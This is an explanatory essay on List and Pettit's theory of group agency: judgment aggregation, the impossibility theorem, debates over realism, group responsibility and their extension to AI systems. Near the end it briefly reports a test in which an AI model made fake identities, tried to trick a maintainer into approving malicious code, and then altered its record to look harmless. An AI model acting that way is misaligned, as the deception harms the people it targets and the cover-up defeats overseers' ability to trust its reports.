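# List and Pettit's "Group Agency" and its use in debates about AI agency

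## How a group can be an agent: List and Pettit's theory

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit ask whether a company, church, state or other organised body can be an agent in its own right, or whether talk of what a company wants is only shorthand for what various people in it want. They answer that some groups really do have beliefs and goals and act on them, and they call these "group agents" to distinguish them from mere collections of people. The book has three parts. The part on possibility explains what agency requires and whether a group could have it. The part on design covers how to organise a group so that it gets its facts right, gives members no reason to game its procedures and respects their rights. The part on status covers responsibility, personhood and what it is to identify with a group.

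*Group agency and social ontology*, List's short account of the project, makes two claims that are in tension. The first is that good social science often has to ascribe beliefs and goals to groups as well as to individuals. The second is that group agency has individualistic foundations, so it requires no group spirit beyond the members. Much of the theory is an effort to keep both claims, and it relies mainly on a piece of logic about voting. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, later treats group agents and AI systems as two kinds of non-human agent.

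### What counts as an agent

On List and Pettit's theory, an agent meets three conditions. It has representational states, which encode how things are, and motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be. It can also act on these states, pursuing its goals in line with its beliefs.

The book's example of an agent is a simple robot, which Pettit (2023) describes again in *Five elements of group agency*. Its one goal is to set upright the bottles, cups and glasses on a table top. When the receptors that scan the table register a bottle on its side, the robot rolls over to it, grips it and levers it up. It can do this for bottles of various sizes at various distances. It can fail in belief, as when odd lighting misleads it about where a bottle is, or in action, as when it knocks a bottle near the edge onto the floor. In Pettit's view, a sunflower that turns with the sun is not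 an agent, because it reliably produces a result without adjusting its means to significantly different circumstances.

The same demand for flexibility separates group agents from people who just do something together. Suppose strangers on a beach see a child in danger and form a human chain into the water. They act jointly, but nothing about how they are organised determines what the group would have done if it had had a life raft or been on a crumbling cliff. A company or a church has procedures for deciding such things, and these stay in place when its members change. Pettit adds that human members, unlike ants in a colony, have to go along with the procedures knowingly, though not always willingly, since a worker who would otherwise starve still takes part.

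Nobody can observe a belief inside a company, so the usual test of whether it meets the three conditions comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. To take the intentional stance towards a system is to ascribe beliefs, desires and rationality to it and predict its behaviour from them. This works very well for people but is pointless for a volcano, which physics predicts better. Economists and students of international relations routinely take the stance towards firms and states, for instance when they model the Cold War as a game between two rational players. Dennett counts as an intentional system anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance".

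Dennett holds that being predictable in this way is all there is to being an agent. List accepts the test, but only as good evidence that a system meets the three conditions, which are what make it an agent. So on List's view, a system could in principle pass the test and still not be an agent.

### The discursive dilemma

A group agent needs beliefs that it can act on, and those beliefs have to come from its members. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) shows why a majority vote on each question is not enough, though Thomas Hobbes thought it was. The paper is about judgment aggregation, which means combining several people's yes-or-no judgments on connected propositions into one set of group judgments. The difficulty arises because the propositions are connected. For example, suppose three members, A, B and C, judge whether p, whether q, and whether "p and q".

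| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member is consistent, but the majority accepts p, accepts q, and denies that both are true. This is the discursive dilemma, which began as a puzzle about courts. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager imagined three judges in a contract case, where p is that there was a valid contract, q is that the defendant's conduct breached it, and the defendant is liable only if both hold. If the judges vote directly on liability, the defendant is not liable. If they vote on the two issues and apply the law to the result, the defendant is liable. Lawyers treated this as a choice between two ways of running a court, but List and Pettit saw a problem for any group that has to give reasons for what it does, including promotions committees and political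 parties.

The votes can also take place on different days. In another of List and Pettit's examples, a party resolves by majority vote to cut taxes in January and to raise defence spending in June. In September it must decide whether to cut spending elsewhere, and the earlier votes bear on that decision whether or not the September majority likes it.

### The impossibility theorem

Would some cleverer voting rule avoid the trouble? The theorem that List and Pettit proved in 2002 rules out a large family of them. In the form it takes in the book, according to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, no way of turning members' judgments into group judgments meets all four of these conditions:

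- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of members' judgments, so long as each member's own judgments are complete and consistent.
- Collective rationality: the group's judgments are also complete and consistent. Completeness means that for each proposition on the agenda the group accepts either it or its negation.
- Anonymity: swapping the members around makes no difference to the result.
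- Systematicity: the group's judgment on each proposition depends only on members' judgments on that proposition, by the same rule for all propositions.

The table above is enough to prove the result for three members. Anonymity means that the rule can't depend on who supports a proposition, and systematicity means that it can't depend on which proposition it is, so it can depend only on the number of supporters. In the table, p, q and not-(p and q) have two supporters each, while their opposites, not-p, not-q and "p and q", have one each.

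Under universal domain, the rule must give an answer for this pattern. If two supporters are enough for acceptance but one is not, the group accepts p, q and not-(p and q), which is inconsistent. If one supporter is enough but two are not, the group accepts not-p, not-q and "p and q", which is also inconsistent. If one and two are both enough, the group accepts both p and not-p. If neither is enough, the group has no view on p, so its judgments are incomplete. No other rule is possible, which completes the proof.

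List extends the proof to larger groups. For an odd number of members, he keeps A, B and C and adds the rest in pairs, one who accepts both p and q and one who rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter to p, one to q and one to not-(p and q), so the three propositions still have equal support and the group must accept all of them or none. Accepting all is a contradiction. If the group accepts none, completeness forces it to accept "p and q", which entails p, and it has not accepted p. For an even number, List constructs a pattern in which "p and q" and its negation have equal support, so the group must accept both or neither.

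The theorem is harder to dismiss than the paradox for two reasons. It covers two-thirds majorities, unanimity and even minority rule, as well as ordinary majority voting. It also assumes that members are ideally rational. Real committee members are not, but dropping the assumption does not help, because a rule that fails when all members are rational still fails when the group may include irrational ones. Kenneth Arrow's famous theorem about combining people's rankings of options follows from a generalised version of this one.

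### Ways out, and what they cost

Any three of the four conditions are compatible, so a group can escape by giving one up.

The group might give up universal domain and hope that the problematic pattern of judgments never arises. List showed that majority voting gives consistent results if the members can be lined up from left to right so that, on each proposition, everyone who accepts it stands to one side of everyone who rejects it. With an odd number of members, the person in the middle is then always in the majority, so the group's judgments match that person's, which are consistent. A, B and C cannot be lined up this way. C is alone on p, B on q, and A on "p and q", so all three would have to stand at an end, and a line has only two ends. Some advocates of deliberative democracy hope that discussion will bring members into this kind of order. Perhaps it sometimes does, but a group that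 relies on it has a procedure that works only for some patterns of disagreement.

Giving up anonymity is simpler, since the group can adopt one appointed person's judgments as its own. Everyone else then loses their say. This also creates a problem for the theory, since Pettit concedes that such a group may be better described as one individual who has got others to do his or her bidding. List and Pettit think company directors hold a milder version of this power, because they keep the company's commitments coherent but shareholders can revolt against them.

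A group could also accept less than full collective rationality. Openly inconsistent judgments would be useless as a guide to action, so the realistic option is to leave some questions open. Suppose there are *k* propositions, counting each with its negation as one. If the group accepts only what more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members support, its judgments are always consistent. Fewer than 1/*k* of the members dissent from any accepted proposition, so the dissenters from all of them together cannot add up to the whole group, and at least one member accepts everything the group accepts. With *k* = 3 the threshold is more than two thirds, which for A, B and C means unanimity. They are not unanimous on any of the three questions in the table, so the group forms no view on any of them. A group that uses this rule will often be unable to act.

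List and Pettit would rather drop the remaining condition, systematicity. The group then gives some propositions priority and derives its views on the rest from them. In the best-known version, the premise-based procedure, members vote only on the premises, and the group's conclusion follows by logic. A, B and C would accept p by two to one and q by two to one, so the group would accept "p and q", although two of the three members reject it.

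The premise-based procedure can override even a unanimous view among a group's members. List and Pettit describe three employees, joint owners of their company, who must decide whether to forgo a pay rise to fund a guard against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of them accepts two of these premises and rejects one, and each rejects a different one. All three therefore oppose the sacrifice, but every premise has majority support, so the procedure commits the company to making it.

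Someone must also decide which propositions count as premises. One member may infer the conjunction of p and q from p and q, while another may be more confident that the conjunction is false and infer that p or q is false. Both inferences are valid, and the choice of premises can determine the outcome. Members who care mostly about the conclusion may also misreport their views on the premises. If they can gain by doing so, the procedure is not incentive-compatible.

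In his later work, Pettit describes a straw vote as the easiest fix. It is looser than the premise-based procedure. Members vote on issues as they come up and check each result against what they have already accepted. If the result fits, it stands, at least for now. If it doesn't, they identify the conflicting votes and talk until they agree which to reject. A, B and C would accept p, accept q, and then reject the conjunction in the third vote. To resolve the conflict, they might drop p, drop q or accept the conjunction after all. This gives the group more freedom than a fixed ranking of premises would. But no formula guarantees an answer, and if nobody gives way, the group fails as an agent and may have to dissolve.

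### Why the group's view is not a tally

Giving up systematicity changes how a group's attitudes relate to those of its members. List and Pettit hold that group attitudes supervene on members' attitudes, meaning that the group's attitudes cannot differ unless something about the members differs. This is the individualistic part of their position. Under the premise-based procedure, however, the group's view on a conclusion depends on members' views on the premises, not on their views on the conclusion itself.

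In the table, the procedure leads the group to accept "p and q" although only A is in favour. If B and C changed their minds and each rejected both p and q, the votes on "p and q" would stay the same, with A for and the other two against. But p and q would now each lose by two to one, so the group would reject "p and q". The members' votes on "p and q" therefore don't determine the group's judgment on it, which depends on what they think about p and about q.

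List and Pettit call this holistic supervenience, meaning that the members' whole sets of attitudes determine the group's whole set. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports, they argue that of the kinds of supervenience they consider, only this one is compatible with robust group rationality. That requirement says a group's attitudes must be complete and consistent whenever each member's are. They conclude that a group can have a mind of its own, in a limited sense. Its members' attitudes determine what it thinks, but polling them on a single question may not reveal the group's view on that question. In extreme cases, List notes, a group may hold an attitude that no member shares, as the company in the safety example does.

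Systematicity combines two demands, that the group decide proposition by proposition and that it use the same rule for each. This leaves a loophole, because a group could drop only the second demand. It might accept each of p, q and "p and q" only when every member does, and otherwise accept the negation. This procedure is always consistent and still goes proposition by proposition, but it heavily favors negations, since a single dissenter commits the group to not-p however many others accept p. A much more recent theorem shows whether a more even-handed procedure could do the same.

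### From yes-or-no questions to estimates

*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List 2026) extends the problem from yes-or-no judgments to quantities. Dietrich and List mainly have expert panels in mind, but also animal groups choosing a direction of travel and systems that combine the inputs of several AI agents. The paper builds on the 2002 theorem rather than the book's account of agency, so its results concern how groups form judgments, whether or not the groups are agents.

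Their main example is a panel of three economists who estimate a country's productivity per worker, its number of workers and its GDP. All three economists agree that GDP is productivity per worker multiplied by the number of workers.

| | GDP per worker (euros) | Workers | GDP (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
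| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
| Average | 103,000 | 30 million | about 3,016 billion |

In each expert's row, productivity times workforce equals GDP, but this does not hold for the panel's medians. The median productivity and median workforce imply a GDP of 2,756 billion, while the median GDP estimate is 2,900 billion. The averages are also inconsistent, implying a GDP of 3,090 billion against an average estimate of about 3,016 billion.

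Dietrich and List prove that the problem extends beyond medians and averages. Their theorem applies whenever the constraints irreducibly tie together three or more variables. It keeps universal domain, collective rationality and anonymity, but replaces systematicity with the weaker condition that the group's value for each variable depend only on members' values for that variable, though the rule may differ between variables. It also requires that a result still stand if one more member comes to support it. The last condition is neutrality: if a subgroup can get one set of estimates adopted when everyone else holds a rival set, it could also get the rival set adopted if the two sides swapped. No rule satisfies all six conditions. The one-dissenter procedure described above breaks neutrality, because a lone member can get a set of denials adopted but not a set of acceptances. So an even-handed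 group that wants to be consistent has to let its view on one question depend on members' views on others, or give up something equally basic.

One reason to require that each variable be decided separately is to protect against manipulation. Under averaging, a panellist who thinks the others' figures are too low can raise the result by reporting a higher figure than he or she believes. This does not work under the median, because exaggerating an estimate that is already above the median leaves the median unchanged. Dietrich and List show that any rule that works on all inputs and is immune to such misreporting must treat each variable separately. Combined with their first theorem, this means that no manipulation-proof rule for connected variables can also satisfy universal domain, collective rationality, anonymity and neutrality. They point out that an opportunity to manipulate is not the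 same as manipulation, which also requires knowledge of what others will report and a willingness to misstate one's own view.

The median does better on accuracy. In 1907 Francis Galton reported on a competition at a country fair in which around 800 people guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198. Dietrich and List prove a more general result. Suppose members judge independently and equally well, and each has a better than even chance of not overestimating and a better than even chance of not underestimating. The median then becomes more reliable as the group grows, and the probability that it is exactly right approaches 1. Inconsistencies also disappear in the limit, because true judgments are consistent with one another.

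Those assumptions are very strong, as List and Pettit acknowledge. Experts read the same reports and talk to each other, and shared evidence sometimes misleads them all. When members merely tend to be competent, larger groups are still more reliable than smaller ones, but their reliability typically levels off short of certainty. That result seems more useful for real panels.

Dietrich and List judge that the median performs reasonably well overall, though it can produce inconsistent estimates. They offer two repairs, both similar to the older solutions. The first relies on the fact that the median is consistent if, for any two members, one gives estimates at least as high as the other's on every variable. Experts 1 and 2 don't meet this condition, since Expert 1's estimate is higher for productivity and lower for the workforce. The second is a premise-based procedure, in which the panel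 multiplies the medians for productivity and workforce and reports a GDP of 2,756 billion. This is always consistent, and nobody can manipulate the premises, but the answer depends on which variables the panel treats as premises. If the panel had started from the medians for productivity and GDP, it would have concluded that the country has about 27.4 million workers, whereas the median of the experts' estimates is 26 million. In a system as interconnected as an economy or a climate, there may be no clear criterion for choosing the premises.

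## Whether group agents are real or a redundant description

Few people object to saying that a company wants to expand or that a state fears its neighbour, but sceptics about group agency object to taking such statements literally. They think everything a company does could be explained by what its people believe, want and expect of one another, so the company's own beliefs and goals would be redundant. List and Pettit think this explanation would leave something out.

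### The case for realism

In the earlier example, A accepts both p and q, B accepts only p, and C accepts only q. The premise-based procedure commits their group to "p and q". An outsider who polled the members on the conjunction would find two to one against it and wrongly predict that the group would reject it. Someone who knew only that the group had accepted p, had accepted q, and kept its views consistent would correctly predict that it would accept the conjunction.

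The second outsider also needs less information. Each member can hold any of four combinations of views on p and q, so there are 64 possible combinations for the three of them. In 16 of these, both p and q win a majority, and in six of the 16 most members still reject the conjunction. The group's attitudes are the same in all 16. Anyone who looks only at those attitudes can ignore how the members' views differ, and the prediction still holds when members leave or change their minds, as long as both majorities remain.

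List and Pettit compare understanding a group with understanding a person. Many different patterns of neural activity could produce the same desire for a cup of coffee, and people predict that someone will go to the kitchen from the desire, without studying neurons. They argue that groups also show patterns of behaviour that an observer will miss by looking only at individuals.

This lets List and Pettit keep their individualism while rejecting both emergentism, which adds a mysterious collective force, and eliminativism, which denies that group agents exist. Pettit and the philosopher Frank Jackson have argued more generally that coarse-grained and fine-grained explanations complement each other, and that which one to prefer depends on one's purpose.

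List and Pettit point out that a group must often believe what few of its members do. They infer from this and from holistic supervenience that nobody can readily reduce facts about the group to facts about its members, or predict the group's views from those facts. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) calls this inference invalid, and the three-member case seems to support this objection. Anyone who knows the procedure and the votes on p and q can work out the group's view of the conjunction. The voting results therefore rule out only a crude reduction, proposition by proposition. The better argument for realism is the practical one, that the group-level description needs less information and stays accurate when the members change.

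### Pettit's reply to the charge of fiction

Group agents may be useful fictions. In 2014 Pettit answered three versions of this view, which the political philosopher Lars Moen sets out in *Groups as fictional agents* (2023) before defending fictionalism himself. In the first, talk of a group's beliefs is a figure of speech for its members' beliefs. The jurist John Austin used such talk for brevity, and the philosopher Anthony Quinton called it plainly metaphorical. The second goes back to Hobbes, who thought that a group has no voice except that of a spokesperson, and that where an assembly speaks for the group, the majority's voice counts as everyone's. In the third, a theorist of international relations may model two states as agents with desires about defence spending while believing that only the people in them have such desires.

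Pettit uses the discursive dilemma against the first two, because if a group's attitudes were just the majority attitudes of its members, they would sometimes be inconsistent. He concedes that some talk of collective agents is metaphorical, as when people say what the bond market or the electorate wants.

Pettit's answer to the third version relies on Dennett. He argues that a group's agency is not fictional if ascribing beliefs and desires to the group reliably makes sense of what it does. This argument works only for someone who accepts that being interpretable as an agent is all there is to being one, a view that Dennett holds and List rejects.

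### Whether an agent has to be coherent

In *Must Group Agents Be Rational?*, a critical notice of the book, the economist Robert Sugden (2012) asked whether a group agent needs complete and consistent judgments. Much of the theory depends on the answer, because the impossibility theorem is a problem only for a group that does. Any other group could take a majority vote on every question and accept the contradictions. Its views would then be just a count of its members' views, and List and Pettit would lose their main reason for saying it has a mind of its own.

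List and Pettit reply that some rationality is part of what makes a system an agent. They list three kinds of standard: an agent's beliefs should fit the facts, its attitudes should fit one another, and its actions should fit its attitudes. A group that acts on majority opinion may commit itself to two incompatible courses of action, and an observer could not then predict what it would do. List and Pettit accept that most agents are fallible, so the standards allow for lapses.

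Wach, in *Internally conflicted group agents*, a 2026 conference talk, argues that a group can be permanently incoherent because of how it is built and still be an agent. Her example is an organisation that publishes equality guidelines while its informal norms work against them. She calls such norms "implicit programming", meaning habits that steer the group towards certain outcomes although it never endorsed them. In her view, these groups still respond to reasons and control their actions, and a theory that excludes them leaves out many of the most important institutions.

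List and Pettit could accept much of this. An observer who knew the organisation's habits could predict whom it would promote, and could treat the guidelines as insincere. That answer would not satisfy Wach, who holds that the group really has both sets of norms. But even if it does, the contradiction stops the group from acting only when a decision depends on it. A committee that has accepted p, accepted q and denied "p and q" can function for years if nothing it does depends on the conjunction. An agent seems to need coherence only in the areas where it acts, and List and Pettit's requirement that group judgments be complete and consistent across a whole agenda seems stronger than that.

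### Members who misreport their beliefs

Another objection is that even if groups can make their judgments consistent, those judgments may be false. Moen (2019), in *Redundant Group Agency*, points out that a group learns about the world from its members, who may have reasons to mislead it. Suppose a member, B, cares mainly about defeating "p and q". B believes p, but knows that the group will derive its conclusion from its judgments on p and on q, and so reports "no" on p.

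| | p | q | Group's view of "p and q" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reports truthfully | accepts, 2 to 1 | accepts, 2 to 1 | accepts |
| B reports "no" on p | rejects, 2 to 1 | accepts, 2 to 1 | rejects |
| B reports "no" on p and C reports "no" on q | rejects, 2 to 1 | rejects, 2 to 1 | rejects |

In the second row, the group rejects p although two of its three members believe it. If p is true, the group has a false belief even though nothing was wrong with the evidence.

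In Moen's own, starker example, all three members of a political party believe that greenhouse-gas emissions cause global warming. Two of them don't think it follows that the party should support cutting emissions, and their priority is to stop it from doing so. Their majority against that link would be enough to block the policy, but neither can be sure how the others will vote. To be safe, both also vote that emissions do not cause warming, so the party denies something that all its members believe. Moen concludes that the party makes no sense as an agent looking at the evidence, but that its behavior is perfectly understandable as the result of three people pursuing their own ends.

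List and Pettit anticipated the problem. They say that a well-functioning group agent has to cope with members who are rational agents themselves, and they want its procedures to be incentive-compatible, so that nobody gains by misreporting. Independence and monotonicity together guarantee this. Independence means that votes on one proposition don't affect the group's view of another. Monotonicity means that extra support for a proposition never turns the group against it. The premise-based procedure violates independence because votes on p affect the group's view of "p and q", which allows B to gain by misreporting.

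One of the book's two remedies is to fit the procedure to what members care about. If they care only about the premises, a vote on the premises gives them no reason to lie. If they care only about the conclusion, the group can vote on that directly, and B can vote against "p and q". But the group would then have rejected the conjunction without deciding whether p or q was false, and Moen argues that an agent has to be able to give reasons for its decisions. The remedy also requires that the propositions people care about be independent of one another, which List and Pettit call a "lucky scenario". When the propositions are connected, the only procedures that reliably work either give one person all the power or sometimes override a unanimous group.

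The other remedy is to change what members want, so that they care more about getting the reasons right and less about the outcome. List and Pettit suggest that this could happen where people crave one another's esteem and give it to those who think in terms of "we". Members would also have to prefer sincerity to conformity. Otherwise, if each expects the rest to reject p and slightly prefers to agree with them, all may vote against p even though they all believe it. List and Pettit admit that it is hard to see how to bring about such a change.

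So the requirement describes Moen's problem accurately but doesn't solve it for a group like A, B and C. He adds that List and Pettit meant their theory to work for real people who behave strategically when it suits them, so they can't defend it by assuming ideal members.

The party's false belief may not defeat prediction. Moen compares the party with a woman named Linda, who denies that emissions cause warming because she doesn't want to consume less. He thinks the cases differ because Linda contains no smaller agents with strategies of their own. But that difference is internal, and on the account of agency he is testing, only success in interpreting behaviour counts. We can make sense of Linda by saying that she denies the science because she dislikes its implications. The same explanation makes decent sense of the party, and suggests that it will keep denying the science for as long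 as the policy is under debate. The explanation works less well for A, B and C, where one person's private decision to lie reverses the result and an outsider could not have predicted this from the group's record. Moen claims only that the intentional stance is less reliable for groups than for individuals. That is plausible, but his examples are invented, so they can't show how large the difference is.

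### Who controls the group's judgments

Moen's later argument is more ambitious because it applies even when nobody lies. List and Pettit say that the group controls its own judgments, since the same votes can lead to different results under different procedures. Moen answers that individuals choose the procedures and vote with them in mind. If B sets the agenda, B can get "p and q" rejected by having the group vote only on that proposition, or accepted by having it vote on p and q separately. A theorem that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s implies that people can manipulate any non-dictatorial voting procedure with three or more possible outcomes.

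If B and C vote strategically, the choice of procedure doesn't affect the result. Suppose each cares most about the premise they accept. Under the premise-based procedure both vote truthfully, and the group accepts p, q and the conjunction. In a direct vote on the conjunction both vote "yes", because accepting it commits the group to p and to q, so the group accepts it again. If they care most about defeating the conjunction, the group rejects it under either procedure. Moen uses the members' preferences to explain what List and Pettit attribute to a group mind. He also thinks strategic voting undermines the comparison of members to neurons, which have no strategies. Both sides accept that one should ascribe no more mentality to a system than is needed to explain its behaviour, and Moen thinks this standard rules out a group mind.

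Moen's argument is weakest in how it identifies those preferences. When B puts only the conclusion to a vote, Moen infers that B wanted the group to reject it, and when B puts the premises to a vote, he infers that B cared more about p. Both inferences are reasonable, but a method that can find a suitable preference behind any result can explain the result only after it happens. To compete with the realist's predictions, Moen would need to know before the vote what B wanted. He also accepts that the agenda-setter may decline on principle to use their power, and that there may be no single member in control.

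### Whether members stay whole

The philosopher Carol Rovane accepts that groups can be agents but argues that List and Pettit don't take the idea far enough. They treat human beings as natural persons who remain the same individual agents however deeply they are involved in a group. Rovane thinks this view is unstable because rational unity is never simply given by nature. She holds that it takes effort and will, and that people can achieve it across a whole human life, across several lives or within part of one.

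When a group achieves unity, the thoughts that make up its point of view are spread across its members' lives. Each member also has thoughts that belong to some smaller point of view. On this account, an employee who reasons from the company's premises all day and from quite different ones in the evening would have thoughts belonging to two points of view, neither of which coincides with the whole person. Unifying a group therefore typically makes its members less unified.

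List and Pettit had already rejected a related suggestion by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, that human beings have multiple identities. They found it "little short of comic" to picture each person as an arena for autonomous voices, which is closer to a dismissal than an argument. Strategic voting offers a better reply. A member who misreports a belief to steer the group is plainly still reasoning as one person, with one set of aims, about how to use a position in the group. Insofar as members behave like this, they have kept the unity that Rovane expects them to lose. But the same behaviour makes the group a poorer agent on Moen's account, which limits how far List and Pettit can rely on this reply. They need members who remain unified and are also mostly sincere.

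### Cooperation without group agents

Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, asks whether science has any use for group agents. She contrasts the book with the work of the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who explains human cooperation by two changes in how individuals think. First, early humans who had to hunt together or starve learned to share a goal with a partner and to see what each role required. Chimpanzees hunting monkeys also coordinate their movements, but on Tomasello's account each is trying to catch the prey for itself. The second change came much later, about 150,000 years ago, when groups had grown too large for everyone to know everyone. People came to rely on conventions that all members knew, and knew the others knew. Spiegel reads Tomasello's talk of a "we" as shorthand for what individuals think and do.

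She argues that List and Pettit have shown at most that talk of group agents is convenient. Thermodynamics describes a gas more simply than an account of every particle would, yet it reduces to statistical mechanics. She thinks supervenience doesn't help, because it assumes that there is a group mind that supervenes. When aggregation yields a contradiction, one could equally say that the members have failed to form a group view, or the members could relax the conditions until they reach a result that most can accept. She also complains that the book gives no example of a group that is easier to describe without any reference to its individual members.

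That last complaint is fair and should be answered with examples from real organisations. The comparison with gases is less damaging than she suggests. Physicists reduced temperature to the motion of particles without concluding that nothing has a temperature, and List and Pettit accept that group agents depend on individuals. Tomasello's theory also doesn't compete directly with theirs. It explains how people became able to hunt together or follow a norm, whereas List and Pettit want to predict what a body with offices and voting rules will do.

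Spiegel's objection to the comparison with minds is stronger. List and Pettit concede that their arguments for group autonomy are "epistemological", since they concern how hard it is to derive a group's attitudes from those of its members. They add that the case for individual minds is of the same kind. Spiegel replies that there are independent signs that individuals have minds, and that nobody has produced such signs for groups.

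### What would settle the dispute

Much of the disagreement is about prediction, which researchers could test with two teams of forecasters. The first team would get an organisation's past decisions, stated commitments and rules. The second would get its members' private beliefs, preferences and expectations of one another, all recorded before the vote. If List and Pettit are right, the first team should do about as well with far less information, and should keep doing well after most of the members have left. If Moen is right, the second team should predict clearly better, especially where members have a large stake in the conclusion and little in the premises. Experiments with laboratory committees could supply the missing figure for how often people lie about a premise when they are paid according to the conclusion. The forecasting study would also bear on Wach's claim by showing whether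 organisations with conflicting norms are harder to predict than others.

Such tests could show whether group agents are redundant in explanation, but perhaps not whether they exist. For someone who follows Dennett, reliable prediction would be enough to show that they exist, and for List it would be strong evidence. Spiegel could accept every prediction and still say that a useful level of description is not a level of existence, so realists could persuade her only with an argument that doesn't rest on usefulness.

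## Responsibility and legal status, from corporations to AI systems

If a company is an agent, it may itself be to blame for what it does, in addition to any blame its managers and staff deserve. Pettit's example is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a car ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found terrible safety standards throughout the operating company, but nobody was held legally responsible to an extent that matched the harm. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a harm for which no individual human can fairly bear full responsibility.

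### When a group can be responsible

Blaming the ferry company would close the responsibility gap, but that doesn't show that the company is to blame. List's *Group Responsibility* (2019) gives the example of a freak stampede in a town centre, where people are hurt although the pedestrians, the police and the local government did nothing wrong. Nobody is responsible, and it would make no sense to blame the crowd. To blame the ferry company, one has to show that it is the kind of thing that can be responsible.

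List and Pettit set three conditions for this:

- The agent faces a normatively significant choice, in which it could do something right or wrong, good or bad.
- It has the understanding and the evidence it needs to judge its options in those terms.
- It has the control it needs to choose between them.

A ferry company that decides how much to spend on safety clearly meets the first condition. It can meet the second because a group can judge whether a practice is too dangerous in the same way it forms any other view, and many companies have ethics committees to do this.

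Control is harder to establish, because everything a company does is done by some person. List and Pettit compare the company to boiling water that cracks a closed flask. One molecule breaks the glass, but the temperature made it nearly certain that some molecule would. Similarly, a company can arrange its affairs so that somebody will carry out its decision. If Moen is right that individual members steer the group's judgments, it is doubtful that companies meet the control condition.

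A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that the book assumes without argument that the three conditions are jointly sufficient for responsibility. List's later papers make the same assumption. It matters more for AI, since critics may think responsibility requires something that people in a company have and a machine lacks, such as the ability to feel guilt.

### Dividing the blame among members

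List accepts that people share responsibility for a group's action if they knowingly and willingly carried it out, authorised it or designed the organisation. But he sees no reason for their shares always to add up to what one person would bear for doing the same thing. He compares members to parts of a body. Even if an artificial agent took over the work of someone's cerebellum, that person's actions would still be their own. The comparison is imperfect, because employees can usually refuse to take part.

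The obvious rules for dividing the blame also have problems. If members are responsible only for the difference they made, then nobody is responsible when a committee of 11 votes nine to two for something terrible, because no single vote changed the result. Under a better rule, members are responsible if their vote was a necessary part of some set of votes large enough to carry the decision. Six votes are enough, and each of the nine supporters belongs to such a set of six, so all nine are responsible.

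Under another rule, whoever voted for the decision is to blame. List's counterexample is a court of three judges who, like the employees deciding on a safety guard, each reject a different one of three premises. None of them thinks the defendant is liable, but the premise-based procedure produces a verdict of liability. If that verdict is unjust, no one is to blame under this rule, because no judge supported it.

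This gap is smaller than it looks. Each premise passed by two votes to one, so every judge cast two votes, and changing either one would have reversed the verdict. If the judges escape blame, it is because each voted honestly and on reasonable grounds, not because they lacked influence. In that case, it is less clear that the court as a whole did anything wrong.

### From companies to machines

List applies the same reasoning to AI. He thinks different kinds of hardware can support agency: biological in people and animals, electronic in robots, and social in companies. He therefore regards a company as a kind of artificial intelligence, made of people following procedures, and corporate responsibility as an existing example of AI responsibility.

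List borrows a definition of responsibility gaps from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A gap arises when something that can act but does not bear responsibility causes harm, nobody else is fully responsible, and a normal human who had done the same would have been responsible. A self-driving car therefore leaves no gap if it hits somewhom no driver could have avoided, but it might leave one if it causes harm by running a red light and its makers, owners and regulators were all diligent. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that makers cannot be responsible for learning machines whose behaviour they cannot predict. List thinks unpredictability alone does not excuse them, but he agrees that such gaps are possible.

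One important difference between companies and AI systems is that a company's attitudes supervene on those of its members, while an AI system's attitudes don't supervene on anyone's. People design and operate the system without being parts of it. List compares designers to parents, who shape their children but do not normally answer for what those children do as adults. That seems generous to designers, since a manufacturer can test a product, restrict its use and recall it. Debates about AI can use the book's definition of agency and its conditions for responsibility, but not its impossibility theorem, because an AI system has no members whose judgments need combining.

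An AI system can have goals without being a moral agent, as a dog can. List says a moral agent must be able to judge its choices as right or wrong and respond to those judgments, and must have the relevant information and control. People could then challenge the system with reasons and get reasons back, which Pettit calls being "conversable". Engineers might write moral rules into the system, which makes its behaviour easier to verify, but the rules are very hard to formulate. Training it on many examples of moral decisions might capture human judgment better, but its behaviour would be harder to verify.

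List did not claim in 2021 that such systems existed. Language models now discuss moral reasons fluently, but it is unclear whether those reasons guide what they do. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, describes the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity test of Mythos 5, an unreleased Anthropic model. To reach its goal, the model created fake identities and tried to trick a software maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A system like this might be able to explain why deception is wrong and still fail List's test.

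### Who pays when an autonomous system causes harm

List proposes that regulators permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings, such as medicine, finance, transport and war, only if the system is itself fit to bear responsibility or its legal representatives have taken on full responsibility for it. Assets or insurance would ensure that victims get paid. The aim is to stop anyone from escaping liability on the grounds that "the algorithm did it". List wants a similar rule for powerful companies, under which the ferry company should never have had permission to run ferries if it was not fit to bear responsibility.

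*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published comment on List, rejects both options for AI. To test its objections, suppose a company runs a hospital diagnostic system that keeps learning from new patients. In one year, the system catches 50 cancers that doctors would have missed and misses 10 that they would have caught.

The comment argues that requiring "moral" AI is too demanding. Such AI may be technically infeasible, and a ban would greatly harm patients when regulators could instead monitor the system and withdraw it if it became dangerous. The example supports this objection, since a better grasp of right and wrong would probably not have helped the system detect the ten tumours. But List's rule would still allow the system if the company accepted liability, so the objection depends on whether liability transfers are acceptable.

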